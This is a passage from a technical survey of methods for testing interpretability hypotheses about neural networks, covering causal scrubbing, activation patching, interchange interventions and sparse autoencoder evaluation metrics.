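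They link the problem to methods that edit facts in a model by changing one layer's weights. Such an edit is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so it can succeed by activating a dormant direction in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This could explain why other researchers found that edits work about as well in layers that don't appear to hold the fact as in layers that do.

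Makelov and colleagues accept that their account is mathematically equivalent to one in which the direction is real and the layer contains two signals about the variable whose effects normally cancel out. But their results suggest that such a direction exists in almost every MLP layer between two components that communicate a variable, and they find it implausible that all these layers store the variable.

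They argue that subspace patching is safer in the residual stream, where they found a direction for the position of the names and confirmed its role by tracing which components write to it and read from it. Another useful check is to replace a component's whole activation. If this has no effect but patching one direction within it does, the direction is suspect.

Vectors fitted by regression are less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for a large effect on the output. In the example, the regression vector for $a$ is $(4,0)$. Using it to change $a$ from $-1$ to $+1$ moves the activation from $(-4,0)$ to $(4,0)$, a value the network does produce, and the output correctly stays the same.

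## Causal scrubbing and the loss it recovers

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones the network computed on other inputs, not with averages. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed the method at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and described it in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). If a hypothesis about a network is right, some of its activations should be interchangeable. Causal scrubbing randomly swaps as many of these as it can and measures how much the loss changes.

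### The recursion

The researcher draws a graph of the network's computation, up to and including the loss, and a second graph of how the hypothesized variables determine one another. They then match each variable to the part of the network that supposedly represents it. The match doesn't specify what the activation should be for any value of the variable.

If a part of a network represents a variable, replacing its activation with one from another input that has the same value of the variable should not hurt the network's performance. If a part doesn't matter, replacing its activation with one from any input should not hurt performance either. Causal scrubbing makes both kinds of replacement throughout the network at once.

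Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes three numbers and gives a true-or-false answer. Parts A, B and C each read all three numbers, and part D combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C doesn't matter. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. One round might go like this:

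1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and keep its label, "true", for scoring.
2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on D's variable. (8, 0, 4) qualifies, because 8 is above 3.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (9, 2, 1). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the second number, such as (1, 3, 6). For C, draw any input, such as (0, 7, 2).
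4. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 9 and take the other two numbers from a random input, giving (9, 4, 8). In the same way, keep the 3 for B and give it (6, 3, 5).
5. Run A on (9, 4, 8), B on (6, 3, 5) and C on (0, 7, 2). Pass the results to D and compare its answer with the reference label.

The network received none of the reference input's numbers, but if the hypothesis is right, its answer should be as good as before. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and averages the loss.

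The draws for A and B both depend on (8, 0, 4), so any correlation between their variables survives. Chan and colleagues prove that, in general, the variables feeding into each node of the hypothesis graph keep the joint distribution they have on real data, and that the inputs are otherwise as random as possible.

When several inputs to the same node don't matter according to the hypothesis, the algorithm takes all their values from one random dataset example. Otherwise the score would depend on how the researcher drew the graph, for example on whether an attention layer appears as one node or as one node per head.

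### Swapping compared with predicting

An encoding model predicts the mean activation among inputs that share the variables $v$. A swap draws a random member of the same group. Let $h$ be the original activation, $h'$ the swapped one and $m=\mathbb{E}[h\mid v]$ the group mean. Since $h$ and $h'$ are independent given $v$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h-h'\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert h-m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert h'-m\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h-m\rVert^2 .$$

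Swapping therefore doubles the squared error. In the earlier example, where the activation is $(3a, b)$, the best prediction with $b$ held fixed is $(0, b)$, which has a squared error of 9. A swap gives $(3a', b)$. Half the time $a'$ differs from $a$ and the squared error is 36, so the average is 18. The researcher has to halve this average before computing the variance explained, which gives the correct 10% instead of −80%.

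The change in loss depends on something else. Suppose the rest of the network turns the activation into an output $f(h)$, the right answer is $y$, and the loss is the squared difference. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(h')-y\big)^2-\mathbb{E}\big(f(h)-y\big)^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),y\mid v)\big].$$

The swapped output has the same overall distribution as the original, so only its relationship with $y$ can change. Among inputs that share $v$, the swapped output is unrelated to $y$. The right-hand side measures how well the original output tracked $y$ within those groups, which is the part of the network's success that $v$ doesn't account for. In the $(3a, b)$ example, holding $a$ fixed gives a covariance of 1 and a rise in loss of 2, as computed earlier.

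Causal scrubbing places no restriction on the map from variables to activations, because a swap depends only on the groups. It therefore gives a perfect score when $v$ is the whole input. It also can't distinguish the pair $a$ and $b$ from the pair $s=a+b$ and $d=a-b$, which define the same groups.

To test a specific encoding formula $\varphi(v)$, a researcher can write the activation $h$ as $\varphi(v)$ plus a residual, $h-\varphi(v)$, and claim that only $\varphi(v)$ matters. Causal scrubbing then replaces the residual with one from a random input. If the formula leaves out information the network depends on, that information is in the residual, so the swap scrambles it. Chan and colleagues consider this more informative than substituting the prediction alone, which sets the residual to zero.

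### A network that checks parentheses

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are both numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer. The model classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the network reads each string from the right and computes, at each position, the proportion of open parentheses from there to the end. A string is balanced if this proportion is exactly one half for the whole string (the count test) and does not exceed one half at any position (the horizon test).

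The researchers believed that head 0.0 computes the proportions, heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, and head 2.1 reports the horizon test. They started with a claim about heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 and made it more detailed step by step. The loss recovered uses shuffled labels as the baseline.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
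| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. As A, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with an open parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| C. As B, and 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D. As C, with a formula for head 0.0's output | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| E. As B, and head 2.1 combines a separate test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
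| F. As E, with a corrected proportion | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| G. As E, with each position's input split into two pieces | 0.81 | 81% | 87% |
| H. As E, with each position's input split into four pieces | 0.69 | 84% | 87% |
| I. D and F together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

Hypothesis B beat A because it was closer to what the heads compute. But no one could have told from A's 88% score alone that anything was wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that causal scrubbing doesn't clearly penalize a variable that correlates strongly with the one the network uses.

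Hypothesis D contains an encoding model. Head 0.0 writes a vector $\bar h_{\text{open}}$ for each open parenthesis and an almost exactly opposite vector $\bar h_{\text{close}}$ for each closed one, and it spreads its attention roughly evenly over the rest of the string. For a proportion $p$, its output should therefore be about

$$\varphi(p)=(2p-1)\,\frac{\bar h_{\text{open}}-\bar h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

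Taking the residual from a random string made no difference to the loss, which gives the formula limited support. When Chan and colleagues replaced head 0.0's whole output on these paths with its output on a random string, the score fell only from 88% to 84%, so even a useless formula could not have lowered it much more.

Hypothesis E is much harder to satisfy. Head 2.1 checks whether the test fails at any position, so the researchers drew its input at each position from a different string, which had to match the reference only on the test result at that position. With up to 40 separate draws, one draw with any sign of imbalance could make the network reject a balanced string. The average loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. The corrected proportion in F accounts for head 0.0 also paying some attention to earlier positions, and it recovered part of the loss.

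Hypotheses G and H are more specific than E and permit more swaps, yet they scored higher. The researchers explain that building each position's input from several unrelated strings diluted stray evidence of imbalance. They don't accept the improvement as real, because G and H also allow the pieces to come from the same string, and sampling them that way gives E's score of 77%.

The scale of the scores is also misleading. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of

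$$-(0.26\ln 0.26+0.74\ln 0.74)=0.573 .$$

On the table's scale, this constant guess recovers 87% of the loss. Five of the nine hypotheses do worse, including hypothesis I, the most complete, whose loss of 1.22 is more than twice that of the constant guess. Such high scores are possible because almost any prediction does well against the baseline loss of 4.30. That loss is high because the network is nearly certain of every answer, so each wrong answer under shuffled labels has a loss of about 11.

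The researchers later acknowledged that they should have included the constant guess. They still think hypothesis I explains something, because the scrubbed network remains very confident and so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. They expect that adjusting its confidence would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The network's 82% accuracy gives them some support, since always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

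### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the method to a language model with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", the head attends to the "ley" that followed "Durs" the first time and raises the probability that "ley" comes next. The researchers identified two such heads in the second layer and tested them on tokens after which induction tends to help.

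Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores measure how much of that 0.053 gap a hypothesis recovers. This baseline differs from the one in the parenthesis study, so we can't compare the two sets of scores.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and copies more of a token's value when its key matches the query better. In the standard account of induction, the query is only the current token's embedding, and the value is the embedding of the token to copy. The key comes from a first-layer head that always copies information from the previous token. The researchers scrubbed everything else from the queries, the keys and the values, first separately and then together.

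| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, with attention patterns taken from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. As 2, with four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, with a simplified version of three of those heads in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

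The standard account leaves out most of what these heads rely on, and it describes the queries least well. Hypothesis 2 improved that description by allowing the heads to match several tokens in a row instead of one.

Hypothesis 3 has the best score but explains less than hypothesis 4. It keeps the previous-token head unchanged, along with three heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The researchers were happy with its score but not with how little it explained. In hypothesis 4, they proposed that the three heads act as if they attended only to the current token, since every copy of a token has the same embedding in the first layer. They computed each head's output on that assumption and took the residual from another text. This raised the queries' score from 87% to 97%, almost as high as with the real heads. As in the parenthesis study, the method tests an encoding model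 by scrambling the part of the activations that the model doesn't predict.

Chan and colleagues also modelled when the previous-token head departs from its usual pattern, for example after a curly quotation mark or the word "a". When they swapped its attention patterns only between tokens of the same kind, usual or unusual, the overall score rose from 86% to 89%.

### Wrong hypotheses with perfect scores

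A wrong hypothesis can escape detection because the formula for the change in loss averages the covariance over groups, so a positive covariance in one group can cancel a negative one in another.

Suppose the input is two random bits and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network always outputs the first bit, so it is wrong half the time. The hypothesis, which is false, is that it outputs the second bit. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and redraws the first, but still compares the output with the right answer for the original input. Before scrubbing, the network was always right when the second bit was 0 and always wrong when it was 1. After scrubbing, it is right half the time in both cases, so the average loss is still 0.5.

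The same thing can happen in a network that does better than chance. Suppose the input is a list of digits followed by one more entry, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The network should output the sum of all the entries, but its output is always 2 too high. The hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter. After the swap, the error is 2 in half the cases, 0 in a quarter and 4 in a quarter, so the mean absolute error is still 2 and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The mean squared error would rise from 4 to 6, which would reveal that the hypothesis is wrong.

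In both examples, the swap corrects some of the network's errors. This can't happen much in the parenthesis network, which makes almost no errors. A language model always makes errors that a swap could correct by accident, so the induction scores are more vulnerable to this effect.

Chan and colleagues give a case in which the hypothesis itself supplies the answer. A network has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" scores 0 in both. The network sensibly guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average score of 0.25 if the modes are equally common.

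Suppose we test the false hypothesis that the network gives its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. For a hard input whose answer is 1, causal scrubbing can draw any input on which the hypothesis predicts 1. Half the time, it draws an easy input on which the network guesses 1, which earns 10 points. This raises the average score to about 2.6, even though the network can't compute the hashes.

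A hypothesis can also be true but too vague to identify the algorithm. If it assigns a whole sorting procedure to one part of the network, it passes as long as that part sorts, because different sorting algorithms are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input. To distinguish them, the researcher has to split the procedure into steps and match each step to a part of the network.

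The test can work well when a network computes in separate steps. Researchers checked this on an artificial network that adds four digits one at a time in a fixed order, testing hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits in the hypothesized order correctly left the loss unchanged, and the loss grew as more of the order was wrong.

### Stricter ways to score the swaps

The cancellation disappears if the researcher compares the loss on each input before and after the swap instead of the average losses. In the two-bit example, the loss changes on half of all runs.

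Another remedy is to compare the scrubbed output with the network's original output instead of the right answer. Replacing $y$ with $f(h)$ in the formula turns the covariance into a variance, so with squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big(f(h')-f(h)\big)^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(h)\mid v)\big].$$

A variance can't be negative, so nothing can cancel. For language models, the equivalent is the KL divergence from the original predictions.

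Some of the method's developers have resisted this change because it requires a hypothesis to explain everything the network does, including its noise. In a network that uses superposition, for example, the variables interfere with each other and add errors that look random. A hypothesis could explain why the network is accurate without predicting any of those errors, and it would then score worse on the divergence. The divergence is the better target for learning what a network computes, though the average loss is reasonable for learning why it performs well.

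Chan and colleagues propose keeping the average loss but letting an adversary forbid some of the swaps that the hypothesis allows. A true hypothesis should survive any such restriction, because each of its swaps is supposed to be harmless. In the two-bit example, the adversary could forbid swaps whenever the second bit is 1. The network would stay wrong on those inputs and become wrong half the time on the others, so the loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. Hypotheses G and H for the parenthesis network would fail in the same way if the adversary required all the pieces to come from the same string.

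One unsolved problem with this proposal is that an adversary may want to redraw the network's graph in a form that doesn't fit the original hypothesis, and there is no known way to combine the redrawn graph with that hypothesis. The researchers behind the proposal also suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false hypothesis.

Even without cancellation, the scores are hard to interpret. One of the developers wrote, in a comment on *Causal scrubbing* a few months after its publication, that their biggest regret was having thought they knew how to interpret the numbers.

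### Interchange interventions and significance tests

Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that share a variable's value and checks that the output stays the same. An interchange intervention usually inserts an activation from an input with a different value and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues, for example, inserted the real activation from a prompt with a different name as a standard for their edits.

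Interchange interventions catch some errors that causal scrubbing misses. In the two-bit example, suppose the activation from the input (1, 0) is inserted while the network processes (0, 0). The hypothesis predicts an output of 0, since the second bit is 0 on both inputs, but the network outputs 1. The test compares the predicted and actual outputs for a particular pair of inputs, so errors on other pairs can't cancel this one.

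Inserting activations from inputs where a variable has a different value can also reveal that the variable is superfluous. In the $(3a, b)$ example, suppose the hypothesis is that the output depends on both $a$ and $b$. Causal scrubbing gives this hypothesis a perfect score because inputs that agree on both variables have identical activations. Extra variables only reduce the number of permitted swaps, so they rarely lower the score. But inserting an activation with a different $a$ leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the output does not depend on $a$.

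Interchange interventions require more of the hypothesis than causal scrubbing does, because the hypothesis has to predict the network's output, including its mistakes. Geiger and colleagues treat the two methods as related in their 2025 theory of causal abstraction, which describes when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one. The theory also covers activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

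Researchers can also use a statistical test to judge a hypothesis about a circuit, the set of parts that supposedly produces a behaviour. The null hypothesis is that scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged. Every hypothesis about the parenthesis network fails this test. The best, B, has a loss of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03, ten standard errors above the intact network's loss. With enough samples, a significance test will reject almost any simplified description of a trained network.

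Standard errors are more useful for comparing two hypotheses. Moving from A to B lowered the loss by 0.22, more than four standard errors of the difference if the samples were independent. Moving from C to D lowered it by 0.02, well within sampling error. The comparison can't establish whether a 93% score is good enough, because that depends on the baseline and on how specific the hypothesis is.

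## Sparse dictionaries, reconstruction error and downstream loss

The methods described so far require researchers to start with a list of variables they suspect matter. For most of what a language model represents, nobody has such a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns one from the activations, and researchers judge it by variance explained and loss recovered, as they would any encoding model. But an SAE's variables are computed from the same activations they are used to predict, so a high score is much easier to get.

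### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE assumes that each activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list $z$ of nonnegative numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of the activation:

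$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{j=1}^{m}z_j\,d_j .$$

The vectors $d_j$, usually of length 1, are the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its entry $z_j$, and it is active on an input when $z_j$ is above zero. The dictionary has more features than the activation has dimensions, from four times as many to almost 300 times as many in the studies below. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimize

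$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(z),$$

where $S$ is a penalty that keeps most of the entries at zero.

Early SAEs for language models used ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, with $S$ equal to the sum of the entries (an L1 penalty). This penalty grows with the size of each entry, so the reconstructions come out too small. For example, if one feature points exactly along an activation of length $r$, minimizing $(r-z)^2+\lambda z$ over the feature's entry $z$ gives $z=r-\lambda/2$. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets an entry to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for each feature, and its penalty depends only on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

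### Why the dictionary has to be sparse

A hypothesis stated in advance can fail because its variables don't determine the activation. An SAE computes its variables from the activation itself, so without a sparsity limit it could hardly fail to reconstruct it. For example, a dictionary with two features per dimension, one for the positive part of the coordinate and one for the negative part, explains 100% of the variance in any set of activations, even random noise, because $x_i=\max(x_i,0)-\max(-x_i,0)$. But this dictionary needs up to 768 active features to describe an activation with 768 dimensions. Limiting an SAE to 64 active features tests whether 64 directions from its dictionary are enough for each activation, and they may not be.

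We can judge the result by what other methods achieve with 64 numbers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models and compared them with principal components. They left out the first component, for reasons explained below. In GPT-2, the next 64 components missed 54% of the remaining variance, the best 64 components chosen separately for each token missed 36%, and the SAE missed 14%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 59%, 47% and 32%. So the learned directions describe real structure in the activations that principal components miss.

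The score still depends on how many active features and how large a dictionary the researcher allows. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, Delisle and Tan's SAE missed 18.3% of this variance with 32 active features, 14.9% with 64 and 11.3% with 128. Doubling the dictionary size at 64 active features reduced the missed variance to 13.1%. Researchers can't tell from these numbers when a dictionary contains the right variables, so they compare SAEs with equal numbers of active features.

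The encoding models in earlier sections, such as a regression on part of speech, can predict the activation for a new sentence from the sentence alone. To find out which SAE features are active, the researcher has to run the network and encode the activation that the SAE is supposed to explain. A good score on new text therefore shows that the dictionary generalizes, but not that anyone knows what its features stand for.

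### A baseline that flatters the loss

An SAE's loss recovered is usually measured against zero ablation. This is a very weak baseline in the residual stream, because it deletes everything the network has computed so far, including the identity of the current token. Ablation raises the loss so much that a reconstruction can make the network's predictions substantially worse and still score close to 100%.

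Delisle and Tan's measurements show how much a high score can hide. When they replaced the middle-layer activations of Pythia-6.9B with SAE reconstructions, the loss rose from 2.97 to 3.20. Suppose that zero ablation left the model guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8. The loss recovered would be

$$1-\frac{3.20-2.97}{10.8-2.97}\approx 97\%.$$

Pythia-1.4B, a model from the same family with a fifth as many parameters, had a loss of 3.19 on the same text. Putting the reconstruction into one layer therefore removed the larger model's entire advantage over the smaller one.

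Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained an SAE with 16 million features and replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Training a model to the resulting loss would take about a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Because loss falls slowly as computation grows, this conversion makes small differences in loss look large. That is useful because the last few tenths of loss separate a strong language model from a much weaker one.

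### Errors that cost more than their size

In 2024, Gurnee tested whether SAE errors in GPT-2 damage the output more than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations with either their SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the real activation, so the squared error was the same. In every layer, the reconstruction raised the loss and the KL divergence from the original predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that reconstruction error was a poor proxy for what researchers want from an SAE.

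The random points may have been too easy a comparison. By the Fisher formula, an error $d$ has an effect on the output distribution of about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$. Suppose that the later layers respond equally to 100 of the 768 directions and not at all to the rest. A random error has about 13% of its squared length in those 100 directions, so an error of the same length that lies entirely within them has 7.7 times the effect. An SAE builds its reconstructions from directions in which real activations vary, and later layers probably respond to many of these. Its errors would then have a larger effect than random ones even if the SAE had no special fault.

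*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) tested two better-matched baselines. One moves the activation towards a random vector with the same covariance as real activations, and the other towards the real activation from another input. The paper reproduced Gurnee's result with the original random points, but the gap mostly narrowed with the new baselines. In layer 6 it nearly disappeared for SAEs with various numbers of active features, while results in other layers varied considerably. Most of the apparent pathology seems to come from the shape of the activation space, though not necessarily in every layer.

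Reconstructions may still differ from real activations in ways that squared error doesn't measure. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that real activations sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect GPT-2's output. Artificial activations built by adding SAE features together behaved more like real ones when they copied the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations, but they still had no plateaus. If activations consisted only of dictionary features, realistic combinations of those features should have plateaus too.

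### What the error contains

Researchers sometimes call the part of the activation that an SAE misses, $e=x-\hat x$, dark matter. If the SAE misses a variable that the network stores along some direction, the error will contain that direction, and a linear map from the activation should predict that part of the error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear map predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. They also found that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

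*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that the roughly half of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) error that can't be predicted linearly from the activations, called nonlinear error, differs in kind from the rest, and that the SAE may introduce some of it. As evidence, it reports that nonlinear error contains fewer features the SAE could still have learned, and that new SAEs trained on it do worse than those trained on the rest. Nonlinear error also accounts for a proportional share of the increase in the network's loss, so it isn't harmless noise. Making the dictionary larger should do little to remove this kind of error. The paper had more success adding a linear prediction from SAEs on earlier parts of the network.

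Half of an SAE's reconstruction error can be linearly predictable even when its dictionary is complete. In the layer with two units and three variables, the directions $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are 120° apart and add up to zero. Suppose that exactly one variable is on half the time, exactly two are on the other half, and the SAE's dictionary consists of these three directions. Each $z_i$ is $w_i\cdot x$ with negative values set to zero. When only variable 1 is on, the reconstruction is exact. When variables 2 and 3 are on, the activation is $w_2+w_3=-w_1$, but $z_2$ and $z_3$ are $\tfrac12$ instead of 1, so the reconstruction is half the right length.

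The error is therefore $x/2$ half of the time and zero otherwise. The best linear prediction is $x/4$, which explains exactly half of the error's variance. This SAE misses 12.5% of the activation variance, although it isn't missing any variable, because a linear encoder with a cutoff can't separate the overlapping directions. A bad dictionary's error can be even more linearly predictable. If an SAE always outputs the mean activation, a linear map predicts all of its error. So the linearly predictable share of an error doesn't measure how many features are missing.

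In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that SAEs miss so much because they must cover too many kinds of text with a fixed number of features. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared these with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on general text. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance at every number of active features and recovered more of the loss.

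O'Neill and colleagues also split the unexplained variance into linear and nonlinear parts. They fit a linear prediction of the error and added it to the reconstruction, and whatever was still missing was the nonlinear part. The medical SAEs left a smaller linear error, as one would expect if they had more features for medical topics. This makes the dictionary more useful for studying medical text, but it also means that the list of variables depends on the text the researcher chose, even though the network is the same.

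### Training on the output instead

Researchers can train an SAE directly on downstream loss. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) inserted the SAE's output into the network during training and minimized the KL divergence between the network's new and original predictions. To preserve the same amount of performance, these end-to-end SAEs needed fewer features in total and fewer active features per token than ordinary SAEs, and their features were no harder to interpret.

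For example, the activation might be $(3a, b)$, with the next layer using only the second coordinate. An SAE with two features, only one of which can be active at a time, minimizes squared error by using both for the sign of $a$. Its reconstruction, $(3a, 0)$, explains most of the variance but recovers none of the loss. If the SAE were trained on the output instead, it would use both features for $b$ and recover all of the loss.

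But end-to-end training ties the SAE's reconstruction less closely to the activation. In the same example, reconstructing the activation as $(-7, b)$ would be just as good as $(0, b)$, because the next layer doesn't use the first coordinate. In a real network, an SAE could therefore produce the right output by a route that the network doesn't normally take, much as a patch along a dormant direction does. For this reason, Braun and colleagues also trained a version that has to reproduce the activations in later layers. Its success is better evidence that the network computes its output from the SAE's features in the usual way.

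### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan identified another problem with variance explained. Variance depends on squared size, so a few very large activation values dominate it. In a transformer's middle layers, some coordinates take enormous values at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, which turn the tokens into attention sinks that attract attention regardless of their meaning. In the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the middle layer's variance.

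Errors along PC1 and errors in the other directions are perpendicular, so their squares add. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained variance is

$$U=w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w_1)\,U_{\text{rest}},$$

where $U_{\text{PC1}}$ and $U_{\text{rest}}$ are the unexplained shares of the variance along PC1 and outside it. The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}}\approx U/(1-w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w_1$ is 99.89%, the variance outside PC1 has an error about 890 times as large as the usual score suggests. The table shows Delisle and Tan's results for seven of the models, with 64 active features. The last column is the increase in cross-entropy when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

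| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Variance explained outside PC1 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 85.9% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 77.4% | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 71.6% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 79.2% | 0.089 |
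| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Qwen ranks best of the seven on the usual score, and the SAE for Gemma-2-9B ranks worst. When PC1 is excluded, Qwen's SAE ranks worst, missing a third of the variance, and Gemma-2-9B's ranks third best. Gemma-2-9B's SAE also increases its model's loss the least. Neither score reliably predicts the increase in loss, since Pythia-6.9B's SAE reconstructs activations outside PC1 better than Qwen's but increases the loss twice as much.

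PC1 matters to these networks. When Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's component along PC1 with the average over all tokens, Qwen's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama's from 2.60 to 4.61. But when they used the average for the token's position, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60 and GPT-2's rose by only 0.004, so those two models use little from PC1 beyond the token's position. Leaving out the first token cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama, but makes almost no difference in Qwen.

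Other encoding tests have the same problem. In GPT-2's middle layer, a single yes-or-no variable marking whether a token is the first would probably explain most of the variance, so a long list of linguistic variables that includes it could score highly because of that variable alone. Loss recovered has the same weakness, because an ablation that destroys the first principal component greatly raises the baseline loss, and a prediction can recover that increase by getting the component right.

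### Features that exist to cancel each other

Massive activations also distort the choice of which features to study. Researchers often rank features by ablation, setting each to zero and measuring how much the loss rises. In models where PC1 dominates, Delisle and Tan found that the top-ranked features were less likely than random ones to reappear in an SAE trained from a different random start, contrary to what one would expect. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

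The reason is that a TopK SAE has many equally good ways to rebuild PC1. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the activation is $av$ with $a$ positive. One feature along $v$ would reconstruct it, but so would the two features

$$d_+=\cos\theta\,v+\sin\theta\,u,\qquad d_-=\cos\theta\,v-\sin\theta\,u,$$

each with the entry $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their parts along $u$ cancel. If we remove both features, the squared error is $a^2$. If we remove only one, the other's part along $u$ has nothing to cancel it, and the squared error is $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At an angle of 80°, that is $8.3a^2$. A feature can therefore look extremely important only because another feature needs it for cancellation.

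Each SAE had between 38 and 106 such features, about 1% of those that were ever active. To confirm the explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four of the most affected models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

An L1 penalty removes the ambiguity, because two slanted features need larger entries than one aligned feature to produce the same vector. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The older ReLU design with its L1 penalty reached 95–100% in every model they compared. Researchers had moved away from that design because it shrinks the reconstructions, and in doing so they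 lost this consistency between runs, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* found that reconstruction error settles long before separately trained dictionaries resemble each other, so it is generally a poor guide to whether they agree.

### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's correction, called bypass, subtracts the PC1 component from each activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back before the reconstruction goes into the network. The network then gets the exact value of PC1, and the SAE can use its features for everything else. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on directions partly aligned with PC1.

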